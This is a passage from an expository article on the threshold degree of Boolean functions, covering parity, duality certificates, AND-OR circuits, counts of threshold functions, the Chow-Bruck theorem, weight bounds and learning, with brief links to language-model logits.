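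*The Polynomial Method Strikes Back* credits the result for AND to Nisan and Szegedy, who also showed that order $\sqrt n$ is enough. A theorem of Paturi covers every decision that depends only on the number of yes inputs. Wesonga's *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026) gives a proof of this theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean. For the rule "yes if at least $t$ inputs are yes", *Dual Lower Bounds for Approximate Degree and Markov-Bernstein Inequalities* (2013) derives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{t(n-t+1)}$, which covers both AND ($t=n$) and majority ($t=(n+1)/2$).

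### Parity needs a score of full degree

The smallest decision that no weighted sum can produce is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is yes when exactly one of them is yes. In the +1/−1 coding this is $-x_1x_2$, so it has a score of degree 2. Suppose it also had a score of degree 1, $a+bx_1+cx_2$. The two input pairs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree must both get negative scores, and those scores add up to $2a$, so $a$ must be negative. The two pairs where they differ must both get positive scores, which also add up to $2a$, so $a$ would have to be positive as well, which is impossible.

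All four combinations matter here because threshold degree covers every input, including inputs that a system never receives. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were two features of a text that never appear together, only three combinations would occur, and a weighted sum could classify those three in any way.

*Parity* extends the exclusive-or to $n$ inputs, up to a reversal of sign. It is the product $\chi(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, which is +1 when the number of noes is even. Minsky and Papert first proved in the late 1960s that its threshold degree is $n$.

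Let $p$ be any polynomial whose sign equals $\chi$ on every input. Then $p(x)\chi(x)=|p(x)|$, which is positive everywhere, so its average over all $2^n$ inputs is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)\chi(x)]>0 .$$

Expanding $p$ into products of distinct inputs lets us compute this average term by term. If a product leaves out some input $x_j$, flipping $x_j$ keeps the product the same but reverses the sign of $\chi$, so its contributions cancel in pairs. The only product that includes every input is $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, and its average against $\chi$ is 1. The average of $p\chi$ is therefore the coefficient of $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ in $p$. Since the average is positive, that coefficient is not zero, and $p$ has degree $n$. Parity is itself a degree-$n$ polynomial with the required signs, so the threshold degree is exactly $n$.

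The same cancellation shows that parity has approximate degree $n$, the value *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity* (2025) also gives. If $p$ has degree below $n$, then the average of $(\chi-p)\chi$ is 1, so $p$ differs from parity by at least 1 on some input. The constant 0 differs from parity by exactly 1 on every input, so no polynomial of degree below $n$ has a smaller maximum error.

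This is a statement about the worst input, and parity looks much easier on average. The polynomial

$$\prod_{i=1}^n x_i-\prod_{i=1}^n(1+x_i)$$

has degree $n-1$, because the two top terms cancel. The second product is zero unless every input is yes, so the polynomial equals parity on all inputs but one. Much lower degrees also go a long way. The total of 1,001 fair coin flips, counted as +1 and −1, lies between −81 and 81 about 99% of the time. Parity alternates from each possible total to the next, so a polynomial in the total with one root in each of the 81 gaps has the right sign throughout that range. A score of degree 81 thus reproduces the parity of 1,001 inputs on 99% of them, while reproducing it on all of them takes degree 1,001. Aspnes, Beigel and colleagues, in *The Expressive Power of Voting Polynomials*, studied this average-case question for decisions in general and found tight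 bounds for parity.

### Certificates that no simple score exists

A linear program can determine whether a decision $f$ has a score $p$ of degree at most $d$. The unknowns are the coefficients of $p$, and each input $x$ imposes one linear inequality on them, $f(x)p(x)>0$. Any solution gives a score. If there is no solution, no such score exists, so a finite computation can rule out infinitely many polynomials. With 20 input variables and $d=3$, the program has 1,351 unknowns and 1,048,576 inequalities, which is within reach of a computer.

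Linear programs come with a duality theorem. O'Donnell and Servedio, in *New degree bounds for polynomial threshold functions*, state the version that applies here. Exactly one of two things is true. Either $f$ has a score of degree at most $d$, or there is a probability distribution $w$ on the inputs with

$$\sum_x w(x)\,f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i=0\quad\text{for every set } S \text{ of at most } d \text{ inputs.}$$

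Under such a distribution $w$, the decision $f$ has no correlation with any product of up to $d$ inputs, including the empty product, which is the constant 1. No such distribution can exist if some polynomial $p$ of degree at most $d$ has the same sign as $f$ on every input. The average of $f(x)p(x)$ under $w$ would be positive, because $f(x)p(x)$ is positive on every input, but it would also be zero, because $p$ is a weighted sum of those products.

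One of them must hold for a geometric reason. Each input $x$ gives a vector whose entries are $f(x)$ times each product of at most $d$ coordinates of $x$. A score exists exactly when some hyperplane through the origin has all $2^n$ vectors strictly on one side. If no such hyperplane exists, the origin is a weighted average of the vectors, and the weights are the distribution $w$.

For parity, the uniform distribution is a certificate for every $d$ below $n$, by the same pairing argument. Other certificates use only a few inputs. Suppose there are three voters and the decision is yes unless the vote is unanimous. One certificate puts weight 1/4 on each of the two unanimous votes, on (yes, yes, no), and on its reversal (no, no, yes). Under this distribution the decision is yes half the time and has zero correlation with each voter, so no weighted sum of the votes produces it. The score $5-s^2$,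 where $s$ is the total, does produce it, so the threshold degree is 2.

Certificates can also be combined. O'Donnell and Servedio use this to prove that when $f$ and $g$ depend on separate inputs, the threshold degree of their exclusive-or is the sum of the two threshold degrees. Multiplying a score for $f$ by a score for $g$ gives a score for the exclusive-or, so the sum is enough. To show that no lower degree works, we draw the inputs of $f$ and $g$ independently from their two certificates. The correlation of $fg$ with a product of inputs is then the correlation of $f$ with its part of the product times the correlation of $g$ with the rest. If the product has fewer inputs than the sum of the two threshold degrees, at least one part has fewer inputs than the threshold degree of its function. The correlation for that part is zero, so the correlation of $fg$ with the whole product is also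 zero. For example, the parity of the majority votes of five separate committees has threshold degree 5, and when each committee has one member, this rule is parity itself.

### Decisions made of ANDs and ORs

Parity is a rather special decision, but some ordinary logical rules also lack simple scores. Minsky and Papert showed this in their book on perceptrons (simple artificial neurons that threshold a weighted sum), which began the study of threshold degree. Their example divides the inputs into $m$ boxes and outputs yes when every box contains at least one yes. This rule is an AND of ORs, and AND and OR each have threshold degree 1.

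Let $t_i$ be the number of yes inputs in box $i$. The product $t_1t_2\cdots t_m$ is zero if some box has no yes and at least 1 otherwise, so $t_1t_2\cdots t_m-\tfrac12$ is a score of degree $m$. If the boxes are large enough, nothing simpler works. Suppose a score has degree $d$. Averaging it over all reorderings within each box keeps its sign and leaves a polynomial in $t_1,\dots,t_m$ of degree at most $d$. Now let a whole number $q$ run from 0 to $2m$, and set

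$$t_i=\big(q-(2i-1)\big)^2 .$$

The answer is no when $q$ is odd, because one of the $t_i$ is zero, and yes when $q$ is even, because none is. The score is now a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $2d$, and its sign changes $2m$ times, so $d\ge m$. The substitution needs each box to have $(2m-1)^2$ inputs. With ten boxes of 361 inputs each, the threshold degree is exactly 10.

The number of inputs $n$ grows like $4m^3$, so the threshold degree is of order $n^{1/3}$. According to Sherstov and Wu, Klivans and Servedio showed some three decades later that every formula with two layers of ANDs and ORs and a number of gates polynomial in $n$ has threshold degree at most of order $n^{1/3}\log n$, so this example is nearly the worst case.

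More layers allow more. Sherstov and Wu construct circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with $k$ layers whose threshold degree is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$n^{(k-1)/(k+1)} .$$

The exponent is 1/3 for two layers, 1/2 for three, 3/5 for four and 4/5 for nine. It approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, and no decision has a threshold degree above $n$, so there is almost no room for improvement when there are many layers. It is still unknown whether a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute a decision whose threshold degree is a constant fraction of $n$.

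Sherstov and Wu build certificates step by step. Each step starts from a decision with a known certificate and replaces each of its inputs with a small copy of Minsky and Papert's function. This multiplies the threshold degree by $m$ but also multiplies the number of inputs by about $m^3$, so on its own it is no improvement. However, the combined certificate puts nearly all of its weight on inputs with relatively few yeses, which have a much shorter encoding. A little weight remains on inputs with many yeses. Earlier methods moved it to the neighborhood of the all-no input, where it outweighed the values already there and changed their signs. Sherstov and Wu instead spread it over exponentially many neighborhoods, so that no sign changes.

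This result is surprising because such circuits are weak. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the 1980s that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates cannot compute parity. Yet some decisions these circuits can compute need scores of nearly the same degree as parity. The usual explanation for a high threshold degree is that the decision contains a parity of many inputs, but that doesn't apply to these decisions.

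### Counting the decisions with simple scores

There are $2^{2^n}$ decisions on $n$ inputs. For small $n$, *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists how many of them come from thresholding a weighted sum.

| Inputs | All decisions | Signs of a weighted sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
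| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 | about 1 in 1.2 trillion |

The two missing decisions on two inputs are the exclusive-or and its opposite.

An upper limit on these numbers comes from looking at scores instead of inputs. A weighted sum with a cutoff has $n+1$ coefficients, so it is a point in a space of $n+1$ dimensions. Each input $x$ cuts this space in two along the hyperplane where the score of $x$ is zero. Moving the coefficients around without crossing any hyperplane changes no decision, so the number of possible decisions is the number of regions that the $2^n$ hyperplanes create. For a score of degree $d$ the same picture holds, with one dimension for each of the

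$$m_d=\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nd$$

possible terms. A classical bound on the number of regions is $2\sum_{i<m_d}\binom{2^n-1}{i}$. It gives exactly 14 for weighted sums of two inputs and 128 for three, where the true count is 104.

Zuev proved in 1989 that the number of linear threshold functions grows roughly like $2^{n^2}$. Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors*, extended this to every fixed degree and found that the base-2 logarithm of the count is approximately $n\,m_d$, so specifying the decision a score produces takes about $n$ bits per possible term. For quadratic scores on 20 inputs, $n\,m_2$ is 4,220, which is also a strict upper limit on the logarithm, while specifying an arbitrary decision on 20 inputs takes 1,048,576 bits.

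### The typical decision

The bound on regions gives a lower bound on the degree that most decisions need. Dividing it by the number of all decisions gives the probability that $2^n-1$ tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than $m_d$ heads. That probability is negligible until $m_d$ gets close to half of $2^n$, which happens at about $d=n/2$. With 20 inputs and degree 9, $m_9$ is 431,910. The expected number of heads is about 524,288, with a standard deviation of 512, so $m_9$ is about 180 standard deviations below the mean. Anthony and Alon independently used this argument to show that almost every decision has threshold degree at least $n/2$, rounded down.

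The matching upper limit took much longer to prove. In 1991 Aspnes and colleagues, and separately Wang and Williams, conjectured that almost every decision has a threshold degree of $n/2$, rounded up or down. Razborov and Rudich proved an upper limit of $19n/20$, and Alon proved one of $0.89n$. O'Donnell and Servedio lowered the limit to $n/2$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ in *Extremal properties of polynomial threshold functions* (2007).

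Their result follows from a fact about random decisions, whose $2^n$ values are independent coin tosses. If we delete a set of terms from the exact expansion of such a decision, the deleted part at any given input is a sum of many small independent contributions, with a variance equal to the deleted share of all $2^n$ terms. If that share is well below $1/n$, the deleted part is so unlikely to be large at any one input that, with high probability, it is small at all $2^n$ inputs. Only a tiny share of the terms have a size above $n/2$ plus a few multiples of $\sqrt{n\log n}$, so we can delete them all. The remaining polynomial even approximates the decision closely, so a typical decision's approximate degree is also about $n/2$. *On Non-Deterministic Representation of Boolean Functions* (2026) finds that writing a typical decision exactly as a ratio of two polynomials also takes degree about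 $n/2$.

This October, 35 years after the conjecture, a preprint removed the extra term. Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, proves that a random decision on $n$ inputs has threshold degree $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ or $\lceil n/2\rceil$, except with probability at most

$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{2^{n/2}}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $c>0$ and all sufficiently large $n$. When $n$ is even, almost every decision has threshold degree exactly $n/2$.

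#### From scores to lost messages

The proof replaces the question about scores with one about repairing damaged messages. It starts from an exact formula for the number of regions, due to Whitney and Zaslavsky. Turn each input into the vector of all its products of at most $d$ coordinates. Toss a coin for every input to decide whether it belongs to a random set $U$. Then the share of all decisions that have a score of degree at most $d$ is

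$$\mathbb{E}\left[(-1)^{|U|-\text{rank}(U)}\right],$$

where the rank is the number of linearly independent vectors in $U$. For weighted sums of two inputs there are 16 possible sets. In 15 of them the vectors are independent, the exponent is zero and the contribution is +1. The set of all four inputs has rank 3 and contributes −1. The total is 14 out of 16, as it should be. In general, if a random half of the inputs almost always gives independent vectors, almost every decision has a score of degree $d$.

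Vectors that are independent modulo 2 are also independent over the real numbers, so it is enough to work modulo 2, where the question becomes one about Reed–Muller codes. The message in such a code is the list of coefficients of a polynomial modulo 2 with degree at most $r$. The sender transmits the polynomial's values at all $2^n$ inputs, and some are lost on the way. The receiver can recover the message if the remaining values determine the polynomial. Anthony shows that the probability that a random decision has no score of degree $d$ is at most twice the probability that recovery fails for the code with $r=n-d-1$ when each value is lost with probability 1/2.

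For two inputs and $d=1$, that code has $r=0$ and sends one bit four times. It fails only when all four copies disappear, which has probability 1/16. Doubling this gives 2/16, which matches the exclusive-or and its opposite being 2 of the 16 Boolean functions on two inputs.

For 20 inputs and $d=10$, the code has $r=9$. The message has 431,910 coefficients, and on average 524,288 values survive, so there are more equations than unknowns. The equations may still not determine the message, because some may follow from others. Anthony's example is a polynomial $a_0+a_1x_1+a_2x_2+a_3x_3$ modulo 2. Its values at 000, 100, 010 and 001 determine all four coefficients, but its values at 000, 100, 010 and 110 leave $a_3$ unknown. The surplus of equations also shrinks relative to the length of the message, like $1/\sqrt n$, so the proof has to cover cases ever closer to the point where repair becomes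 impossible.

The argument relies on the symmetry of Reed–Muller codes, in which no position in the message is special. For events with this much symmetry, the probability of failure rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of loss rates. Anthony uses this to show that any single lost value is almost certainly recoverable even when slightly more than half of the values disappear. This alone does not show that all $2^n$ values can be recovered at once. A comparison due to Pfister, Sprumont and Zémor extends the result to all of them, using the fact that any several independent messages must differ in many positions. The exponentially small failure probability at a loss rate of exactly 1/2 then follows from the code's minimum distance, the least number of positions in which two messages can differ.

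Some exceptions must exist. If just under half of the inputs are fixed and the decision on the remaining $\lceil n/2\rceil+1$ inputs is their parity or its opposite, then the earlier proof shows that its threshold degree is at least $\lceil n/2\rceil+1$. The chance of this is $2^{1-D}$ with $D=2^{\lceil n/2\rceil+1}$. The exponent is larger in size than the one in Anthony's bound by a factor of order $n$, so the true rate of exceptions lies between the two. For odd $n$, Wang and Williams also conjecture an even split between the two central degrees. Anthony shows that at most half of all decisions have the lower degree, and the rest is open. The paper is new, and Anthony credits Claude and ChatGPT with help on one step, an inequality that had to hold even when failures are very rare.

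### What a complicated decision says about its score

Majority and parity on 1,001 inputs both have degree 1,001. Thresholding the sum of the inputs, a degree-1 score, gives majority, but no score of degree below 1,001 gives parity when thresholded. High-order interactions in a decision are therefore not evidence that it came from a low-degree score.

For a typical decision, looking for a score hardly shortens the list of possible terms. On 1,000 inputs, its lowest-degree score has degree 500, and a polynomial of degree up to 500 can include more than half of all $2^{1000}$ possible terms. Choosing terms without regard to degree doesn't solve the problem either. O'Donnell and Servedio's 2007 paper cites a result that, for almost every decision, every score has non-zero coefficients on at least 11% of all possible terms.

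But a typical decision is a table of $2^n$ random bits, and no neural network could store one for 1,000 inputs. The decisions that networks make are among the rare exceptions, which Anthony's theorem doesn't cover. The circuits of Sherstov and Wu are more relevant because they are small enough to build, and they show that a small circuit can still have a high threshold degree. Whether a given model's decisions come from low-degree scores therefore depends on how the model computes them, and finding out requires examining its internal computation.

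## What a low-degree score reveals about its decision, and at what precision

If a system's decision comes from a low-degree score, the first few levels of the decision's Fourier expansion determine all the others. Typical decisions lack this property. Chow proved that the first levels suffice for weighted sums in 1961, and O'Donnell credits Tannenbaum with an independent proof in the same year. Bruck extended the result to scores of any degree in 1990.

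### The theorem of Chow and Bruck

Let $f$ be the sign of a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $d$ that is never zero on the $2^n$ inputs. If a +1/−1 function $g$ has the same Fourier coefficients as $f$ on every product of at most $d$ input variables, then $g=f$.

The proof compares two averages. At each input, $f(x)p(x)=|p(x)|$, while $g(x)p(x)$ is $|p(x)|$ where $g$ agrees with $f$ and $-|p(x)|$ where it doesn't. So

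$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)p(x)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[g(x)p(x)],$$

and the two sides are equal only if $g$ agrees with $f$ everywhere, because $|p(x)|$ is never zero. But $p$ has no terms above level $d$, so each average uses only the low coefficients:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)p(x)]=\sum_{|S|\le d}\hat f(S)\,\hat p(S),\qquad \mathbb{E}[g(x)p(x)]=\sum_{|S|\le d}\hat g(S)\,\hat p(S).$$

These sums are equal by assumption, so $g=f$.

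Some versions of the theorem, such as the one in *Stability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Gopi, 2013), compare $f$ only with other linear decisions, but the proof doesn't require the other function to have a simple score, or even to be a yes/no function. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2018) states the theorem for every $g$ with values between −1 and 1, which includes rules that toss a biased coin before answering.

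For the three-person vote, $d=1$ and the four low coefficients are a constant of 0 and 1/2 for each voter. Of the 256 functions of three inputs, only majority has these coefficients. A constant of 0 means that exactly four of the eight inputs get a yes. A coefficient of 1/2 on a vote means that this vote adds up to 2 over the four yes inputs, so the vote totals of those inputs add up to 6. The eight inputs have totals 3, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −3, and the only four that add up to 6 are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which belong to the inputs where yes has a majority.

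For other decisions, the same four numbers can reveal very little. De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012) point out in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* that all the low coefficients of a parity of two or more inputs are zero. With three inputs, eight functions have all four numbers equal to zero: the three pairwise products, the product of all three votes, and the opposites of these four.

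Conversely, if $f$ has no score of degree $d$, there is a certificate $w$, a distribution under which $f$ is uncorrelated with every product of up to $d$ inputs. Let $g(x)=f(x)\,(1-c\,w(x))$, where $c>0$ is small enough that $c\,w(x)$ never exceeds 2. Then $g$ differs from $f$ but stays between −1 and 1 and has the same coefficients up to level $d$. So the coefficients up to level $d$ single out $f$ among all functions with values between −1 and 1 exactly when $f$ has a score of degree at most $d$.

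The three-vote rule that returns yes unless the votes are unanimous needs a score of degree 2. Its certificate puts weight 1/4 on each of four inputs, so choosing $c=8$ reverses the answer on those four and gives the same rule with the third vote reversed. Both rules have a constant of 1/2 and coefficients of 0 on the individual votes, so these four low-degree coefficients do not distinguish the two rules.

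### A short description of a long expansion

The expansion of a 1,001-person majority has $2^{1000}$ non-zero terms, one for every odd-sized group of voters. By Chow's theorem, the 1,002 coefficients at levels 0 and 1 determine all the interaction terms. The theorem doesn't depend on majority's symmetry, so it also applies to a vote with a thousand different weights.

Each low coefficient is an average of $2^{1001}$ values of +1 or −1, so it has at most $2^{1001}+1$ possible values and takes about 1,001 bits to write down. All 1,002 of them take about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while a table of an arbitrary decision on 1,001 inputs would take $2^{1001}$ bits. O'Donnell counts the possible coefficient values in this way to show that there are at most $2^{n^2+O(n)}$ linear threshold functions on $n$ inputs, which agrees with Zuev's estimate.

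Typical decisions have no such short description. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (Chen, 2026) answers a question of Vershynin by showing that nearly every decision shares its coefficients up to a given level with another decision, until that level gets close to $n/2$. The argument is by counting. With 20 inputs there are 21,700 coefficients up to level 5, each with at most $2^{20}+1$ values, so about 434,000 bits are enough to write down the whole list. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ decisions on 20 inputs. Each list can belong to at most one decision that shares it with no other, so at most one decision in about $2^{614{,}000}$ has a list to itself.

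In the other direction, Chen proves that the coefficients up to level $n/2 + O(\sqrt{n\log n})$ determine nearly every decision. For these decisions, the expansion cut off at that level has the same sign as the decision on every input, so Chow's argument applies. Anthony's 2026 theorem shows that nearly every decision has threshold degree $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ or $\lceil n/2\rceil$, so by Bruck's theorem the coefficients up to level $\lceil n/2\rceil$ are enough, without the extra term.

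### One decision, many scores

The theorem recovers the decision, but it doesn't recover the score inside the system that made it. Take five voters and give the first one three votes:

$$\text{sign}(3x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5).$$

The first voter loses only when all four others vote the other way. This holds whenever the first voter has strictly between 2 and 4 votes, so all of those scores produce the same decision on all 32 inputs. Every linear threshold function has many scores that produce the same decision, as O'Donnell notes, because a small enough change to the weights moves no input across the cutoff.

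These scores can disagree about which decisions were close. If the first voter has 2.1 votes, they win by 0.1 when three of the four others are opposed and lose by 1.9 when all four are. With 3.9 votes, they win by 1.9 against three opponents and lose by 0.1 against four. Even a complete record of the decisions therefore doesn't show how close a system came to deciding differently.

Using the low coefficients as weights can give the wrong decision. In this example they are 7/8 for the first voter and 1/8 for each of the others. With those weights, the first voter would win even against all four others, which gives the wrong answer on 2 of the 32 inputs. Chow's proof shows that only one decision fits the coefficients, but, as Diakonikolas and Kane remark, it gives no procedure for finding a score.

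### Odd-max-bit and exponential weights

A score with few terms can still take many bits to write down if its weights have to be very precise. The standard example is *odd-max-bit*, which *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (Podolskii and Proskurin, 2022) defines on inputs valued 0 or 1. The answer is yes if the last 1 is at an even position or if there is no 1, and no if the last 1 is at an odd position.

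This is a decision list, a chain of if-then-else rules in which the first condition that holds settles the answer: if $x_n=1$, answer according to whether $n$ is even, otherwise look at $x_{n-1}$, and so on. It is also a linear threshold function, with the score

$$1-2x_1+4x_2-8x_3+16x_4-\dots$$

The weight on the last 1 is larger than all the smaller opposing weights put together, so it settles the sign.

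Doubling is slightly more than necessary, but exponential growth is unavoidable. Scale any linear score for odd-max-bit so that it is never closer than 1 to zero, which is automatic for whole-number weights. The constant is then at least 1. Each later weight has to outweigh the opposing weights before it, with 1 to spare, so by working up from the first position one gets minimum sizes of

$$2,\;2,\;4,\;6,\;10,\;16,\;26,\;42,\dots$$

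These are twice the Fibonacci numbers. With 100 inputs the last weight is at least $7\times10^{20}$, so the narrowest margin is less than $1/(7\times10^{20})$ of the largest weight. An error of that relative size in the score can change a decision.

The huge weights, and the precision they require, matter only for rare inputs, at least when the input bits are fair coin flips. All but one input in 1,024 have at least one 1 in the last ten positions, so ten weights no larger than 110 reproduce the decision on at least 99.9% of inputs.

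#### Trading degree for weight

Interactions can take over some of the work of large weights. Define the *weight* of a whole score as the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which have to be whole numbers. (This has nothing to do with Fourier weight.) Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, cite a 1994 theorem of Beigel that every score of degree $d$ for odd-max-bit has weight at least

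$$2^{\Omega(n/d^2)},$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor in the exponent.

The proof divides the positions into blocks and builds a sequence of inputs on which the size of the score keeps doubling. Suppose that some input with all its 1s in the earlier blocks has the score $+M$. Turning on $k$ of the odd positions in the next block must change the answer to no for every $k\ge1$. Averaging the score over all choices of the $k$ positions gives a polynomial in $k$ of degree at most $d$. It equals $M$ at $k=0$ and is negative at every later whole number up to the number $m$ of odd positions. The same sudden jump at the end of a range forces an approximation of AND to have degree of order $\sqrt m$. If $m$ is a large enough multiple of $d^2$, a degree-$d$ polynomial can make the jump only by falling below $-2M$ for some $k$, so some input has a score below $-2M$. The next block repeats the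 argument with even positions and the opposite sign. There are about $n/d^2$ blocks, and on 0/1 inputs no score can exceed its weight, so the weight must be at least exponential in $n/d^2$.

Podolskii and Proskurin prove that Beigel's lower bound is tight, up to a constant factor in the exponent, for degrees up to order $(n/\log n)^{1/3}$. In that range, every decision list has a score of degree $d$ and weight $2^{O(n/d^2)}$. This improves on the bound of Klivans and Servedio, whose exponent was larger by a factor of $\log^2 d$. Podolskii and Proskurin also cut the list into blocks of about $d^2$ positions. A polynomial of degree about $d$ approximates the answer within one block and equals 0 when the block has no true condition. Multiplying the block polynomials by geometrically growing constants ensures that the first block with a true condition determines the sign of the score. With a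 million inputs and degree 100, the exponent drops from about a million to several hundred, ignoring constants. At degrees above about $n^{1/3}$, Servedio, Tan and Thaler's lower bound of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n/d})}$ is stronger than Beigel's.

Podolskii and Proskurin show that sparse inputs also reduce the weight. If at most $k$ of the $n$ inputs are ever 1 at the same time, a degree of order $\sqrt k$ brings it down to $n^{O(\sqrt k)}$. This setting is closer to the sparse features of language models than unrestricted inputs are. A degree below about $\sqrt k$ doesn't give this reduction, and Beigel's bound still holds there.

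### How large the weights can get

Every linear threshold function has a score with whole-number weights. To see how large they need to be, consider all the scores that produce a given decision and stay at least 1 away from zero. They form a region with flat sides, and at a corner of this region the score is exactly +1 or −1 on $n+1$ independent inputs. The corner is thus the solution of $n+1$ linear equations in which every number is +1 or −1. By Cramer's rule, each weight is a ratio of two determinants with the same denominator, so multiplying through by that denominator gives whole numbers. By Hadamard's inequality, none of them exceeds

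$$(n+1)^{(n+1)/2}=2^{O(n\log n)} .$$

For 100 inputs, this bound is a 102-digit number, while odd-max-bit needs weights of up to 21 digits. Håstad constructed a linear decision that needs weights of size $n^{\Omega(n)}$, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor in the exponent.

*Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (Podolskii, 2013) extends the same question to higher degrees. The determinant argument still works, with one unknown per possible term, and shows that weights of at most $n^{O(dn^d)}$ suffice. For every constant $d$, some decisions need weights of $n^{\Omega(n^d)}$. When $d$ may grow with $n$, some need doubly exponential weights, at least $2^{\Omega(2^{2n/5})}$.

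One of Podolskii's examples generalizes the question of which of two binary numbers is larger. With 42 inputs, it has a score of degree 10, but every score of that degree has weight at least $2^{502}$, or about $10^{151}$. Allowing higher-degree interactions makes much smaller weights possible. The exact polynomial for the decision, built by adding up one product per input pattern, has weight at most $3^{42}$, or about $10^{20}$. So the lowest-degree score is sometimes a poor choice when the coefficients have to be stored, and the choice between few terms and small coefficients depends on the decision.

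### Recovery from approximate coefficients

In practice, the low coefficients are estimates from samples. For a decision on 1,001 fair-coin inputs, estimating all 1,002 low coefficients to a combined error of 0.01 (the square root of the sum of squared errors) takes about 10 million random samples. The theorem requires an exact match, so it leaves open whether a decision that nearly matches the coefficients is nearly the right decision.

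Chow's proof gives part of an answer. Let $\delta$ be the combined difference between the low coefficients of $f$ and $g$. The average of $(f-g)\,p$ is twice the average of $|p|$ counted only where the two decisions disagree, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|p(x)|\;\mathbf 1_{f(x)\ne g(x)}\big]\;\le\;\delta\,\|p\|_2 ,$$

where $\|p\|_2$ is the root mean square of the score. Disagreements can therefore be common only where the score is close to zero. For a large majority vote, the bell curve says how many such inputs there are, and the fraction of disagreements comes out at no more than about $0.9\sqrt\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, any rival agrees with majority on at least 91% of inputs.

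Other scores are close to zero, relative to their size, on a large fraction of inputs, and for them this argument fails. Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways around the problem when the score is linear. O'Donnell and Servedio replaced the decision by a nearby one whose score is seldom close to zero. They showed that a tolerance of about $2^{-1/\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, keeps the disagreement below order $\varepsilon$, whatever the number of inputs. De and co-authors, building on work by Goldberg, used the geometry directly. If a linear score is extremely close to zero on many inputs, then nearly all the disagreements lie exactly on some hyperplane. Repeating the argument within that hyperplane gives a second one, then a third, until too few inputs remain to hold the disagreements. This improved the tolerance to

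$$\delta=\varepsilon^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))},$$

and there are examples where it can be no larger than $\varepsilon^{\Omega(\log\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. So in general the tolerance has to shrink faster than any fixed power of $\varepsilon$, whereas for majority it only shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$. Their algorithm for finding a score takes time polynomial in $n$, multiplied by $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}$. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ in O'Donnell and Servedio's algorithm was doubly exponential.

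For $d>1$ there was no useful bound, even for special cases of quadratic scores, until Diakonikolas and Kane proved that a tolerance $\kappa(\varepsilon,d)$ independent of $n$ exists for every degree. Their algorithm takes time of order $n^{2d}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed error. However, $1/\kappa$ grows like the Ackermann function, where each extra degree moves up a level in a sequence that runs through multiplication, exponentials and towers of exponentials. The result therefore proves that recovery is possible but doesn't give a usable error bar. Diakonikolas and Kane expect the true growth for a fixed degree to be only a little faster than polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

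Estimating the coefficient on a product of $d$ inputs requires seeing only those $d$ inputs and the outcome. An observer who sees the result of each election and one vote of their choice can therefore approximately reconstruct a weighted voting rule. For a score of degree $d$, seeing $d$ inputs at a time is enough. This method of reconstruction depends on the inputs being independent fair coin flips.

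### Learning a score from examples

An observer who sees whole inputs and their outcomes can drop that assumption. The linear program that finds the coefficients of a degree-$d$ score also works with one inequality per observed example instead of one per possible input. According to Klivans and Servedio, this is the standard way to learn such decisions, and it takes time $n^{O(d)}$. The result is accurate on new inputs from the same source, whatever the source, if the number of examples is roughly proportional to the number of unknowns divided by the acceptable error. With 1,000 input variables, going from a linear score to a cubic one raises the number of unknowns from 1,001 to about 167 million.

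The program returns any score that fits, which may not be the score the system uses. It also requires every label to be correct, because one wrong label can leave the inequalities without a solution. For fair-coin inputs, Diakonikolas and Kane's theorem completes the analysis of an algorithm that tolerates an adversary corrupting a fraction $\kappa(\varepsilon,d)$ of the examples.

The size of the weights matters when examples are scarce. Klivans and Servedio run Winnow, an algorithm that multiplies its weights up or down after each mistake, on all products of up to $d$ inputs. If the decision has a score of degree $d$ and weight $W$, the algorithm makes at most order $W^2 d\log n$ mistakes, however the examples arrive, and takes about $n^d$ steps on each one. A larger weight can therefore increase the number of examples it needs. For a decision list that uses $k$ of the $n$ inputs, a linear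 score can have weight exponential in $k$. Raising the degree to about $k^{1/3}$ reduces the logarithm of the weight to about $k^{1/3}$, both up to logarithmic factors, and Beigel's theorem limits this trade-off. In 1990, Blum posed the open problem of whether any algorithm can learn decision lists in time polynomial in $n$ from a number of examples polynomial in $k$ and $\log n$.

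## Choosing among many outputs, and decisions that feed further decisions

A yes/no decision compares one score with a cutoff. A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The rule that picks the largest is *argmax*. Let $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$ be the logits of $K$ outputs. Output $c$ wins when

$$z_c(x)-z_j(x)>0\quad\text{for every } j\ne c,$$

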